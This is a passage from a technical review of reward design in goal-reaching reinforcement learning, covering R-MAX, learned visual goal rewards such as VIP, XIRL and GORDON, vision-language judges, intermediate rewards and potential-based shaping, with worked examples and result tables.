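Starting with a high value estimate for every state and lowering it with experience is an old idea. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) justified it formally in *R-max*. Their algorithm, R-MAX, keeps a model of where each action leads and what reward it gives. At first the agent assumes that every action in every state gives the maximum reward, and it follows the best plan under this model. Once it has tried an action often enough in a given state, it replaces the assumption with what it observed. The agent therefore either collects a good reward or reaches something unfamiliar and learns from it, without having to choose between exploring and exploiting.

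Goal similarity acts like R-MAX's estimate of value, in that both start high everywhere and fall as the agent rules places out. In R-MAX the designer sets the high starting values deliberately, while in the single-goal agent they arise because untrained representations are all alike.

Bastankhah and colleagues also trained the single-goal agent's representations on data that R-MAX collected. The resulting policy could reach the goal, but not consistently. When the data came from another single-goal agent, the policy reached the goal consistently. R-MAX's exploration doesn't shape the representations as well, though it may look similar to a single-goal agent's.

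R-MAX has a guarantee that the single-goal method lacks. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, it achieves a nearly optimal average reward within a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and the time the best policy takes to achieve its average. Yet for a maze with 100 squares, a planning time of 100 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, their formula requires more than 10¹⁶ trials of each action in each square before the agent treats its effect there as known.

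*DISCOVER* (2025) comes closer to a guarantee for reaching one hard goal. Its method selects practice goals that are new, achievable and relevant to the target, and the paper proves that choosing goals this way is efficient in a simplified setting called a linear bandit.

### A dense reward that nobody wrote

If this explanation is right, a single goal is more like a dense reward than it first appears. The designer supplies only the goal, but the agent uses its own data to build a reward that varies from state to state and gives it feedback long before it succeeds.

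The reward also changes during training, which helps the agent escape dead ends. Goal similarity may at first draw the agent towards a wall, as a reward based on straight-line distance would, but the similarity falls after repeated failures.

However, goal similarity is a poor measure of how far an agent has got with a task. Before the first success, it decreases in the starting room and in every doorway the agent has used, even though the agent must pass through them to reach the goal. It mainly reflects where the agent has looked without finding the goal.

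The reward can also mislead the agent. Unlike potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards for intermediate progress, goal similarity doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The detours through the patch show that an error in the representation can send the agent out of its way. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest using the room with the opposite representation to keep agents out of unsafe areas, but a designer who does this is once again writing part of the reward, as a penalty for entering the room.

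### Where the explanation is weakest

The second theorem assumes that the goal's representation stays fixed and that all other representations start with the same goal component. This symmetry breaks as soon as the agent enters a new room and adds that room's squares to the data. In the experiments, similarity still kept falling when the agent pursued a single goal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

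In the worst case, the agent has to rule out every state before it finds the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues expected neural networks to reduce this problem, because lowering the similarity of one state also lowers it for nearby states. They tested this in an 11 × 11 four-room maze against an agent that received a reward for reaching the goal plus a bonus for novelty. In one version, a room contained a number that changed at random, like the picture on an untuned television. In another, the agent could move along an extra dimension that had nothing to do with the goal. After 300,000 steps, the agents had visited these shares of all possible states:

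| Maze | Single goal | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 82% |
| With random number | 36% | 91% |
| With irrelevant dimension | 40% | 65% |

The single-goal agent wasted much less effort on the irrelevant states. It also succeeded more often in the ordinary maze (98% compared with 90%), although it still searched nearly all of that maze. The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference.

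The analysis covers only goal-reaching tasks, not rewards in general. Bastankhah and colleagues extended the table-based version to two goals by combining the goals' representations, and the agent visited both in many episodes.

Later studies, also co-written by Eysenbach, have tested related ideas on harder tasks. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) removed the goal and rewarded the agent for visiting states whose futures the critic predicted poorly. The agent explored widely, but not when a single network scored the state, action and future state together. Like the lookup-table test, this result suggests that exploration depends on giving states their own representations.

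The critic's training task can also become too easy to produce a useful reward. In *Scaling the Horizon of Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Cho and colleagues trained agents to stack blocks by applying forces directly to the blocks. The blocks moved so little at each step that the critic could identify the correct future almost every time by picking the nearest candidate state, without learning what the actions did.

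Yan and colleagues made the task harder by drawing 12 examples from each attempt, so many of the wrong answers came from the same attempt as the right one. They also reduced the bonus for varied actions. The agent then learned to stack four blocks, which PPO with a dense reward failed to do. Stacks of six or more remained difficult.

For longer tasks, the agent may also need intermediate targets. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, used the same kind of representations to calculate waypoints between the current state and the goal. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes, with a single goal at the most distant point of each. The agent with waypoints succeeded more often than an ordinary contrastive agent, and three of the four other methods never succeeded. On a tower of eight cubes, their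 agent made little progress with only the final goal and no waypoints.

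## When does a picture of the finished task work as a reward?

The single-goal agents in Liu, Tang and Eysenbach's experiments received exact coordinates. A robot in a kitchen usually has only camera images, so the easiest way to specify its goal is to arrange the finished scene and photograph it.

The neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers is called an encoder, and the list is called an embedding. If φ(g) is the embedding of the photograph and φ(o) that of the current view, the robot receives at each step

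reward = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two lists. If φ(g) is (3, 4) and φ(o) is (0, 0), the reward is −5. If the robot's actions then change φ(o) to (3, 1), the reward rises to −3. Comparing raw pixels would work badly, because a change in the light can alter more pixels than moving a cup does.

Researchers usually train the encoder beforehand and then freeze it, so it gives the same reward for the same view no matter how often the robot gets stuck there. A contrastive critic, by comparison, keeps learning from failed attempts.

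### Learning the encoder from videos

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, trained an encoder on videos of people doing everyday tasks, filmed from the person's own viewpoint. They treated the last frame of each clip as the goal and wanted the distance d from any frame to the goal to reflect the number of frames left. If every step costs 1 until the goal, the right distances satisfy

d(now) = 1 + γ · d(next)

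At γ = 0.99, a frame 10 steps from the end should have a distance of about 9.6, and a frame 100 steps from the end about 63. The training loss has two terms:

(1 − γ) · average of d(first frame) + ln [ average of exp(1 + γ · d(next) − d(now)) ]

The first term pulls the opening frame towards the goal. The second term grows when a frame is closer to the goal than the next frame's distance allows, which spreads the middle frames out in order. Neither term contains actions, so the method can learn from human videos with no record of what the person's muscles did.

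VIP then rewards the robot for reducing the distance, by paying d(now) − d(next) at each step. This equals

−(1 − γ) · d(next) + [ d(now) − γ · d(next) ]

where the bracket is a potential-based shaping term. The best policy is therefore the same as under a reward proportional to the negative distance. That guarantee doesn't extend to the real task, because a policy that is best at reducing the distance can still fail if the distance is wrong.

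Ma, Sodhani and colleagues tested VIP on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each seen from three cameras. A search program tried many action sequences and kept those with the highest reward. It solved about 30% of the tasks with VIP's reward, and 44% when it could try more sequences. With rewards from other encoders, more search often lowered the success rate, a sign that the program was reward hacking by finding views that scored well without progress on the task. An agent that learned by trial and error instead succeeded 40% of the time with VIP's reward and never with a sparse reward.

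On a real robot, VIP's reward helped pick out the most useful moments in about 20 demonstrations per task. The resulting policies folded a towel in 90% of 10 trials and closed a drawer in all 10, compared with 20% and 50% for behaviour cloning. All of these tasks were short, with the simulated ones lasting 50 or 100 steps.

A year later, *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended VIP to goals described in language. It keeps VIP's loss for images and adds an InfoNCE loss that matches the last frame of each video to its written description. A user can then specify the goal as a photograph or a sentence, and the reward measures how similar the current view is to it. VIP's loss reduces to the InfoNCE loss, up to a constant, when the video only repeats its last frame and the goal is a sentence.

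Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, had taken another approach, called temporal cycle consistency, which needs several videos of the same task:

1. Pick a frame from one video, such as frame 10.
2. Find the most similar frame in a second video, using a weighted average of its embeddings.
3. Find the frame in the first video that is most similar to that average.
4. Penalise the squared difference between the starting frame and the returning frame. Returning to frame 14 instead of 10 costs 16.

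The easiest way to reduce this penalty is to give the same stage of the task similar embeddings in every video, regardless of the performer's speed or body. The goal is the average embedding of all the demonstrations' final frames, rather than one photograph. In a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task, agents learned faster with a reward based on this goal than with several other learned rewards, even when the demonstrations came only from agents with different shapes.

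XIRL did much worse in a later test. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained with XIRL on two short tasks with a simulated arm succeeded in 1.2% and 0% of attempts. The test had only 25 demonstrations per task, whereas Zakka and colleagues had 1,000 per agent for the sweeping task.

### Irrelevant details in the picture

An encoder may respond to the wrong parts of an image. *MARVL* (2026) plotted the embeddings of images from five simulated tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, and found that they clustered by viewpoint rather than by task. With such an encoder, a small camera movement could change the reward more than the robot's progress on the task does.

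The robot's arm causes a similar problem because it is large and moves constantly, while the object may be small and still. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives examples in which CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, ranks two frames in the wrong order because the biggest visible change isn't the one that matters for the task.

Goal images can also limit a policy to the objects it was trained on. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the goal image with a mask, a black-and-white layer that marks the target object in the current view. The reward is based on the size of the marked area, which grows as a camera mounted on the arm approaches the object. Their robots reached both familiar and new objects 99% of the time. But a mask only identifies the target, so it suits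 "reach the apple" better than "put the apple in the drawer and close it".

### States that only look finished

The embedding of a failed attempt can be very close to that of a successful one, as with the empty closed drawer or a gripper that makes the right movements without holding anything. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a success and a failure with nearly identical arm movements. A reward based on similarity to a video of the task gave the two nearly the same score. Agents trained on that reward alone could score well by copying the arm's motion without moving the object.

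More training doesn't fix this, because the agent is already collecting nearly the maximum reward. The system needs a separate check for success.

### When the distance has to rise first

*ReLAM* (Tang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that must press a button on the far side of a wall. Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0), where the first number is its horizontal position and the second is its height. The button is at (4, 0), and a wall at horizontal position 2 reaches height 2. The gripper moves one unit at a time. For simplicity, suppose the embedding distance equals the straight-line distance to the button. The table shows one of the shortest routes and the reward for each change in distance.

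| Move | Position | Distance | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 4.00 | |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3.16 | −0.16 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 3.61 | −0.44 |
| 4 | (1, 3) | 4.24 | −0.64 |
| 5 | (2, 3) | 3.61 | +0.64 |
| 6 | (3, 3) | 3.16 | +0.44 |
| 7 | (3, 2) | 2.24 | +0.93 |
| 8 | (3, 1) | 1.41 | +0.82 |
| 9 | (3, 0) | 1.00 | +0.41 |
| 10 | (4, 0) | 0.00 | +1.00 |

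After the first move, the gripper is against the wall and every available move increases the distance. Going over the wall brings three negative rewards in a row before the rewards turn positive. This is still the best policy, because the full route earns 4 in total and staying at the wall earns 1. But if an agent makes small changes to its behaviour, each one lowers its reward.

Using the negative distance as the reward at every step has the same drawback. After eight moves, a gripper that went over the wall has a total reward of −24.4, while one that stopped at the wall has −24. The route over the wall gives the higher total only from the ninth move. An agent with a short episode or a strong discount would get more reward by stopping at the wall.

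An encoder whose distance measured the number of moves remaining would avoid this, because the distance would fall by one with each move along the route, from 10 to 0. VIP is trained to produce such a distance, but a frozen encoder may not do so in a scene unlike its training videos.

Adding an intermediate target also solves the problem. If the gripper's first target after reaching the wall is the point (1, 3), its distance to that point falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 as it rises. From there, the distance to the button falls on every move. ReLAM generates such targets automatically. It tracks a few points on the objects and the arm through demonstration videos, and marks the frames where the points change direction most. A model learns to predict where the points should be at each of these frames. The robot then earns a reward for bringing the points closer to the next predicted positions, with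 a bonus for each set it reaches.

### GORDON: objects instead of pixels

Protopapa and colleagues designed GORDON to deal with all three problems. It learns from videos, but its encoder receives a graph of the scene instead of the pixels. Each node is an object with a type and a bounding box, and each edge gives the distance between two objects.

GORDON removes the robot from the graph, so moving the arm cannot change the reward unless an object also moves. It then averages the remaining nodes into one embedding, giving a weight of 2 to objects that have moved during the attempt and 1 to the rest. An object keeps its higher weight until the attempt ends, so the embedding retains information about completed stages.

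The encoder trains with temporal cycle consistency, as in XIRL, and a second loss for reconstructing the objects' types and boxes from the embedding. The goal is the average embedding of the demonstrations' final scenes, and the basic reward is the negative distance to it.

GORDON adds a success classifier to catch states that only look finished. The classifier is a small network trained on the demonstrations, with the last 3% of each labeled as success and the rest as failure. When its estimated probability of success passes a threshold, the robot receives a bonus of 5.

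For long tasks, GORDON also finds the stages itself:

1. Train a reward for the whole task and plot it over each demonstration. It tends to stay flat and then jump when something important happens, such as a box opening.
2. Treat the large jumps as boundaries between stages. Two jumps give three stages.
3. Train a new encoder, reward and policy for each stage, using the end of that stage as its goal.
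4. Run the policies in order, switching when the system detects that a stage is complete. A motion planner moves the arm to the next policy's starting position.

On the three tasks for which Protopapa and colleagues plot the reward, the boundaries lie close to the stage endings marked by the simulator.

They tested GORDON on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs per task and 16 test attempts per run. Three tasks are short, and four have two or three stages that the robot must complete in order. On the short tasks, GORDON used one undivided reward and one policy. The comparisons included hand-made rewards with access to the simulator's exact state, and RoboHorizon, a system in which a language model divides the task and writes the stage rewards. Success rates on the full tasks were:

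| Task | Hand-made, undivided | Hand-made, divided | RoboHorizon | GORDON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match objects to regions | 81.3% | – | – | 91.2% |
| Take umbrella out | 100% | – | 75.2% | 92.5% |
| Put rubbish in bin | 100% | – | 74.8% | 98.8% |
| Put item in drawer | 0% | 62.5% | 48.2% | 95.0% |
| Put shoes in box | 0% | 68.7% | 31.2% | 81.5% |
| Take shoes out of box | 0% | 41.2% | 36.5% | 56.2% |
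| Empty a container | 0% | 23.8% | 40.5% | 64.8% |
| Average of the last four | 0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 74.4% |

On the long tasks, GORDON averaged 35.3 percentage points higher than RoboHorizon and 25.4 points higher than the divided hand-made reward. XIRL and the earlier object-based method GraphIRL completed none of them.

The undivided hand-made reward taught agents part of each long task. They opened the drawer in every attempt and completed the first stage of the two shoe tasks in 96.2% and 92.0% of attempts, and that of the container task in 20.0%. They never completed a second stage.

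### What the division changes

Dividing the hand-made reward into stages raised average success on the long tasks from 0% to 49.0%. The stage rewards may not account for all of this gain, because the division also replaced one policy with two or three. Each policy had a simpler job, practised from starting positions near its own stage, and had a motion planner to reposition the arm. If the training budget applied to each policy separately, a three-stage task also got three times as much training.

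GORDON's 74.4% has the same confound. Protopapa and colleagues do not report how a single policy performs on the long tasks with GORDON's undivided reward. They also did not test a single policy whose reward changes from stage to stage, which would separate the two effects. The comparison behind the 25-point gap is fairer, because both systems had several policies and ran them in the same way. It suggests that GORDON's learned rewards are at least competitive with hand-made ones. But the results varied a lot between training runs. On the task of taking shoes out of the box, the standard deviation was 33 points for GORDON and 40 for the hand-made reward, so the 15-point difference there could be chance.

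The 35-point gap is weaker evidence because Protopapa and colleagues copied RoboHorizon's figures from its own paper, which used a different simulator and a different kind of learning algorithm. To check that the simulators were comparable, they trained agents on the umbrella task in both, and the agents reached 100% in each.

A test on the shoe-packing task shows how much the distance contributes by itself. Each row below uses a separate policy for each stage.

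| Reward within each stage | Open box | First shoe | Second shoe | All three in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86.4% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| True success bonus only | 98.8% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance plus true success bonus | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Distance plus learned success bonus | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |

The distance to the goal was enough to teach the robot to open the box. Placing a shoe also required a success bonus, even with the task already divided. The bonus failed on the second shoe without the distance, so the distance seems to guide the robot towards the right area, and the bonus seems to distinguish a shoe in place from one that is nearly in place.

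Removing the pixels also made the reward more robust to colour changes. When Protopapa and colleagues changed the colours in the scene without retraining the encoders, XIRL gave failed attempts better total scores than successful ones. GORDON's scores stayed the same, which the design almost guaranteed because the simulator supplied the object labels and boxes directly. A real camera would need an object detector, and a change in colour or lighting could cause detection errors. But GORDON's reward still separated successes from failures when the researchers added random errors of about 1 cm to each box's position.

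The drawer task here has only two stages, opening the drawer and putting the item in, so it doesn't test whether GORDON works when the final stage reverses the first.

### Photographs of the intermediate stages

A person can also supply the stages as pictures. *Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) extracts them from a demonstration video by looking for abrupt changes in an existing encoder's embedding. *Dexterous Manipulation from Images* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) needed no demonstration. Its system, AVAIL, trained a real robot hand with four fingers and 16 joints. It is hard for a person to guide such a hand through a whole task, and much easier to place the hand and the object in a few key positions and photograph them.

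To train the robot to attach a hose connector, the user provided 300 images for each of four stages: reaching, grasping, turning the connector and inserting it. AVAIL trained a classifier for each stage, with the user's images as examples of success and the robot's own experience as examples of failure. The classifier's output was the reward for that stage, and each stage had its own policy. The user also labelled which stage should come next in different situations, so if the robot dropped the connector, it could go back to grasping instead of continuing the insertion.

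The robot practised without supervision for up to 48 hours. After 36 hours, it inserted the connector about 80% of the time and hooked a rope onto a handle about 95% of the time. With a kitchen brush, it succeeded at least 80% of the time on each stage after about 18 hours. These figures are for individual stages. If a robot succeeded 80% of the time on each of four stages, it would complete all four in sequence only 41% of the time, assuming failures were independent and it never retried.

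Xu and colleagues compared different numbers of stages in a simulated task of picking up a valve. An agent with images of only the final state made no progress. An agent with two stages, picking the valve up and putting it back, made some progress, and AVAIL, with more stages, did best. The comparison measures more than the value of intermediate rewards, because here too the extra stages came with extra policies. The extra stages also helped the robot set up its next attempt, since nobody returned the valve to its starting position. An agent with images of only the finished task gets no reward for undoing it to practise again.

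### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers questions about them. A designer can show such a model the goal picture and the current view and ask whether the task is complete, instead of measuring the distance between embeddings.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judge images from a task to close a tap. The model judged every test image correctly when it also had pictures of the starting scene and the finished task. With only the current view, its accuracy was 42%. The goal picture is therefore useful even to a model that understands the written instruction.

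The position of the robot's arm could still mislead the judge. When it differed a lot from the position in the goal picture, GPT-5.5 answered "failure" for 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures, so its answers gave no indication of whether the tap was closed. When the arm was in a similar position, GPT-5.5 judged all the images correctly.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues designed their system, VLMeg, to address this weakness. A video generator, adapted with three to five expert videos, produces a video of the task being done, starting from the robot's opening view. The last frame becomes the goal picture for that attempt. After the attempt, VLMeg selects the view most similar to the end of the generated video and shows it to the judge. If no view is similar enough, it skips the judge and gives no success reward. VLMeg also gives a dense reward for following the generated video.

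VLMeg outperformed five reward models on 12 simulated tasks, and removing either the judge or the dense reward made it worse. So, like GORDON, it relies on both a visual distance for guidance and a separate check for success. On a real robot arm, it learned to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube, with a person stepping in to help during training. RoboReward, the rival system in that test, did not reliably distinguish near-successes from real ones.

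The judge can also compare images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) prompts the model to choose which of two images is closer to the goal. The prompt instructs the model to look first at the state of the target object and to consider the gripper's distance only if that state is the same in both. This rule serves a similar purpose to GORDON's removal of the robot from the graph.

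Some judges use images from more than one moment. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) estimates the change in progress between two views, given pictures of the start and the goal and a record of what the robot has done so far. *RoboJev* (2026) gives its judge the written instruction and ten frames spread evenly over the whole attempt. In principle, those frames could show whether a robot checked inside a drawer before closing it, which a picture of the final scene cannot. But RoboJev estimates only whether the attempt succeeded, so an agent trained on that estimate alone would again have a sparse reward.

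## What do intermediate rewards gain, and what do they cost?

GORDON and AVAIL used a separate policy for each stage, so their results don't show what the extra rewards contributed. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) kept a single policy and changed the rewards. They found that intermediate rewards cut the computation needed to find a route to the goal but may lead the agent to settle on a longer one.

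Their theory covers one-way intermediate states, which give a reward and which the agent can enter at most once per episode. If a player in a game can pick up a key but not drop it, picking up the key is one-way. Reaching a square in an ordinary maze or opening a drawer isn't, because the agent can leave the square and return, or close the drawer and open it again. A designer can make such events one-way by recording which stages the agent has already been rewarded for. *Video2STL*, for example, rewards only new stages.

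### Eight sweeps or three

Zhai and colleagues measure computation in sweeps of value iteration, a method for calculating the value of every state when the effects of all actions are known. Every value starts at zero. Each sweep then updates all the states at once:

new value of s = the largest, over all actions, of [ reward + γ · old value of the next state ]

A reward therefore spreads backwards by one step per sweep. In their example, a 4 × 4 grid with walls, the goal is eight steps from the start. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, the value of the start stays at zero until the eighth sweep, and before that an agent there has no reason to prefer one move to another.

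Two one-way states on the route divide the eight steps into gaps of 3, 2 and 3. If these states also give a reward, the values in all three gaps fill in at the same time, so three sweeps are enough. The table shows the values along the route with a reward of 10 at the goal, a reward of 1 at each one-way state, and γ = 0.9.

| Steps from start | Goal only, 3 sweeps | Goal only, 8 sweeps | Intermediate rewards, 3 sweeps |
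|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.78 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.31 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.90 | 1.81 |
| 3 (first one-way state) | 0 | 6.56 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 7.29 | 1.00 |
| 5 (second one-way state) | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 7 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

In the last column, the value drops at the first one-way state because the agent has just collected that reward. The drop does no harm because the agent can't go back to collect it again.

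In general, intermediate rewards reduce the number of sweeps needed from the number of steps in the whole route to the number in the longest gap between rewards. Five equal stages would cut a 500-step task from 500 sweeps to 100. If one stage took 400 steps, the task would still need 400 sweeps, so the spacing of the rewards matters more than their number.

Sweeps measure calculation, but a robot that doesn't know what its actions do also has to find the rewards by trial and error. Zhai and colleagues therefore tested Q-learning, which uses the agent's own attempts to estimate the return from each action in each state (its Q-value). In a small maze with a single route, they gave a reward of 10 at the goal and, in one version, 1 at each of several marked squares. After 36 episodes, all 100 agents with the extra rewards could solve the maze, compared with 10 of the 100 without them.

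In a second maze, the agent had to collect keys and unlock doors, and one version gave a reward of 2 for each key or door. After 40 episodes, 90 of 100 agents with these rewards could reach the goal, compared with 3 of 100 without them. After 160 episodes, all 100 agents with the rewards could reach it, compared with 74 without. The second maze isolates the effect of the rewards better, because both versions contained the keys and doors. In the first maze, the marked squares appeared only in the version that rewarded visiting them, and they disappeared once visited, so the agent could also use them to tell how far it had got. Intermediate rewards also helped three algorithms that use neural networks, including PPO, in both mazes.

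### Food and survival in Pacman

Zhai and colleagues also trained agents on a small version of Pacman, in which the player must eat all the food before a ghost catches it. Winning paid 10 and being caught cost 10. Eating is one-way, because a pellet is gone once Pacman has eaten it. They tested four combinations of extra rewards and measured how often the agent won over 1,000 trials:

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
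|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for eating food made learning much faster but hardly changed the final result. After 1,000 episodes, the agent without food rewards would have seemed unable to learn the game, but 500 episodes later it was winning nine times out of ten. That agent did get some feedback before its first win, because it was penalized for being caught. A robot that gets no rewards or penalties until it succeeds might take far longer to catch up, or might never catch up.

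Adding a survival reward of 1 point per step to a food reward of 1 reduced the final win rate from 98.4% to 12.9%, even though the agent must stay alive to win. Because longer games brought more reward, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost usually caught it in the end.

### How the shortest route gets lost

When every successful route passes through the same one-way states, they all yield the same intermediate rewards, and the shortest route is still the best. But most of the practical tasks that Zhai and colleagues considered offer a choice of routes. In the video game Dota 2, for example, three roads lead to the enemy's base, with three towers on each.

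When there are several routes to the goal, the agent may take a longer one for two reasons. The first is that rewards near the start reach it in the first few sweeps, so an agent with little training goes from one nearby reward to the next. In one of Zhai and colleagues' grids, the agent took such a detour after one or two sweeps and switched to the shortest route after more sweeps. The second is that the longer route may give more total reward, in which case more training doesn't help.

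A third maze shows both effects. It had three routes to the goal, the shortest taking 12 steps and passing the fewest doors. Each key or door paid 2. Agents trained with a final reward of 10 or 1,000 took these average numbers of steps:

| Episodes | Final reward 10 | Final reward 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

Almost all the agents reached the goal from 150 episodes onwards, so the final reward mainly affected which route they took. With a final reward of 10, they settled on a 24-step route that earned 12 points from keys and doors, while agents on the shortest route earned about 4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that final reward is worth about 3.1 (10 × 0.9¹¹) on the short route and about 0.9 (10 × 0.9²³) on the long one. The difference of 2.2 was too small to outweigh the points from the extra keys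 and doors. With a final reward of 1,000, the difference is about 225, and the agents eventually took the short route.

A designer can therefore protect the shortest route by making the final reward much larger than the intermediate ones. Zhai and colleagues' theory guarantees quick progress from one intermediate reward to the next only when the final reward isn't much larger. In the maze, though, the larger final reward did not harm early learning. After 50 episodes, it led to 71 wins out of 100, compared with 64 with the smaller one.

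Penalties along the route need similar care. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the only route to a goal with a reward of 10 passes through a state with a negative reward. The agent still goes to the goal if the penalty is 1, but stays away if it is 10, because the route's total reward is then negative.

### Rewards that an agent can collect again

If an agent can collect an intermediate reward repeatedly, it may never finish the task. In another of Zhai and colleagues' examples, the goal gives a reward of 10, and a state on the way gives 100 each time the agent enters it. The agent can re-enter that state by bumping into a wall. At γ = 0.9, doing so forever has a discounted return of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the agent won't reach the goal however much computation it uses.

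A repeated reward can cause this even when it is smaller than the final one. If the goal is one step away, staying in the loop gives a higher return than leaving whenever the repeated reward is more than (1 − γ) times the final reward. That threshold is 1 point in this example and would be 0.1 at γ = 0.99, so the high discount factors that suit long tasks also make loops more attractive.

In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It could therefore keep collecting rewards by riding in circles around the starting point, which it did, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

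*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with four states in a row leading to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, every other move loses 1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each step forward, a step forward that stops short of the goal earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. An agent can earn any amount by repeating this, so it has no reason to go on to the goal.

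Zhai and colleagues recommend small rewards for events the agent can repeat. Their example is OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, which received 5 for winning, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, and 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained. Small rewards make loops less attractive but don't rule them out, and the designer still has to guess how small the rewards need to be.

### Potential-based shaping

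Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four states could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added intermediate rewards.

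The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted total of extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second term contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later potential except the last. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total after T moves:

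γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so it can't change Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below one, and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy then receives the same extra amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds however bad the potential is, and it extends to near-optimal policies.

In tasks that end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and can distort the agent's choices. Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing, and dropping the object on the floor ends the attempt. One policy drops the object at step 50, in a state with a potential of 0.9. Another finishes at step 200, in a state with a potential of 1. At γ = 0.99, the leftover term gives the first policy 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.54. The second policy gets about 0.13 from the leftover term and 0.14 from the real reward, or 0.27 in all, so the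 robot earns more by dropping the object.

The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end, including failures. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why this works. Each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, but no move follows the last one to subtract what it added. If the final potential is zero, the last move adds nothing that would need subtracting. The robot that drops the object then gets no reward, and the one that finishes gets 0.14. A fixed time limit needs a similar condition.

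Stage rewards can also take this form. One of Ng and colleagues' test tasks, which Klassen describes, is a grid where the agent must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. If t is a rough guess at the number of steps for the whole task and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential is

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

This estimates the remaining steps, assuming the five legs are equally long and the agent is halfway through the current one. For t = 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag, so without discounting, each flag gives a reward of 10.

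In Zhai and colleagues' setup, the agent keeps its rewards for keys and doors. If the designer used those rewards as a potential, the agent would give the points back when it reached the goal. The 24-step route would then earn nothing extra for its additional doors, so the 12-step route would be best even with a final reward of 10.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward of another form might change the best policy if the designer knows nothing further about the environment. Knowledge about the environment can make other forms safe. In Zhai and colleagues' single-route maze, for instance, an agent must collect every intermediate reward to reach the goal, so the rewards don't favour one successful route over another.

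### An agent that waits just before the end

An agent can also put off finishing without going round in a loop. Suppose a progress reward pays the robot its current score, between 0 and 1, at every step, and the episode ends when the robot succeeds or after 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a robot that holds a score of 0.9 for all 500 steps earns

0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 89

A robot that finishes at step 100 can earn at most

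1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 63

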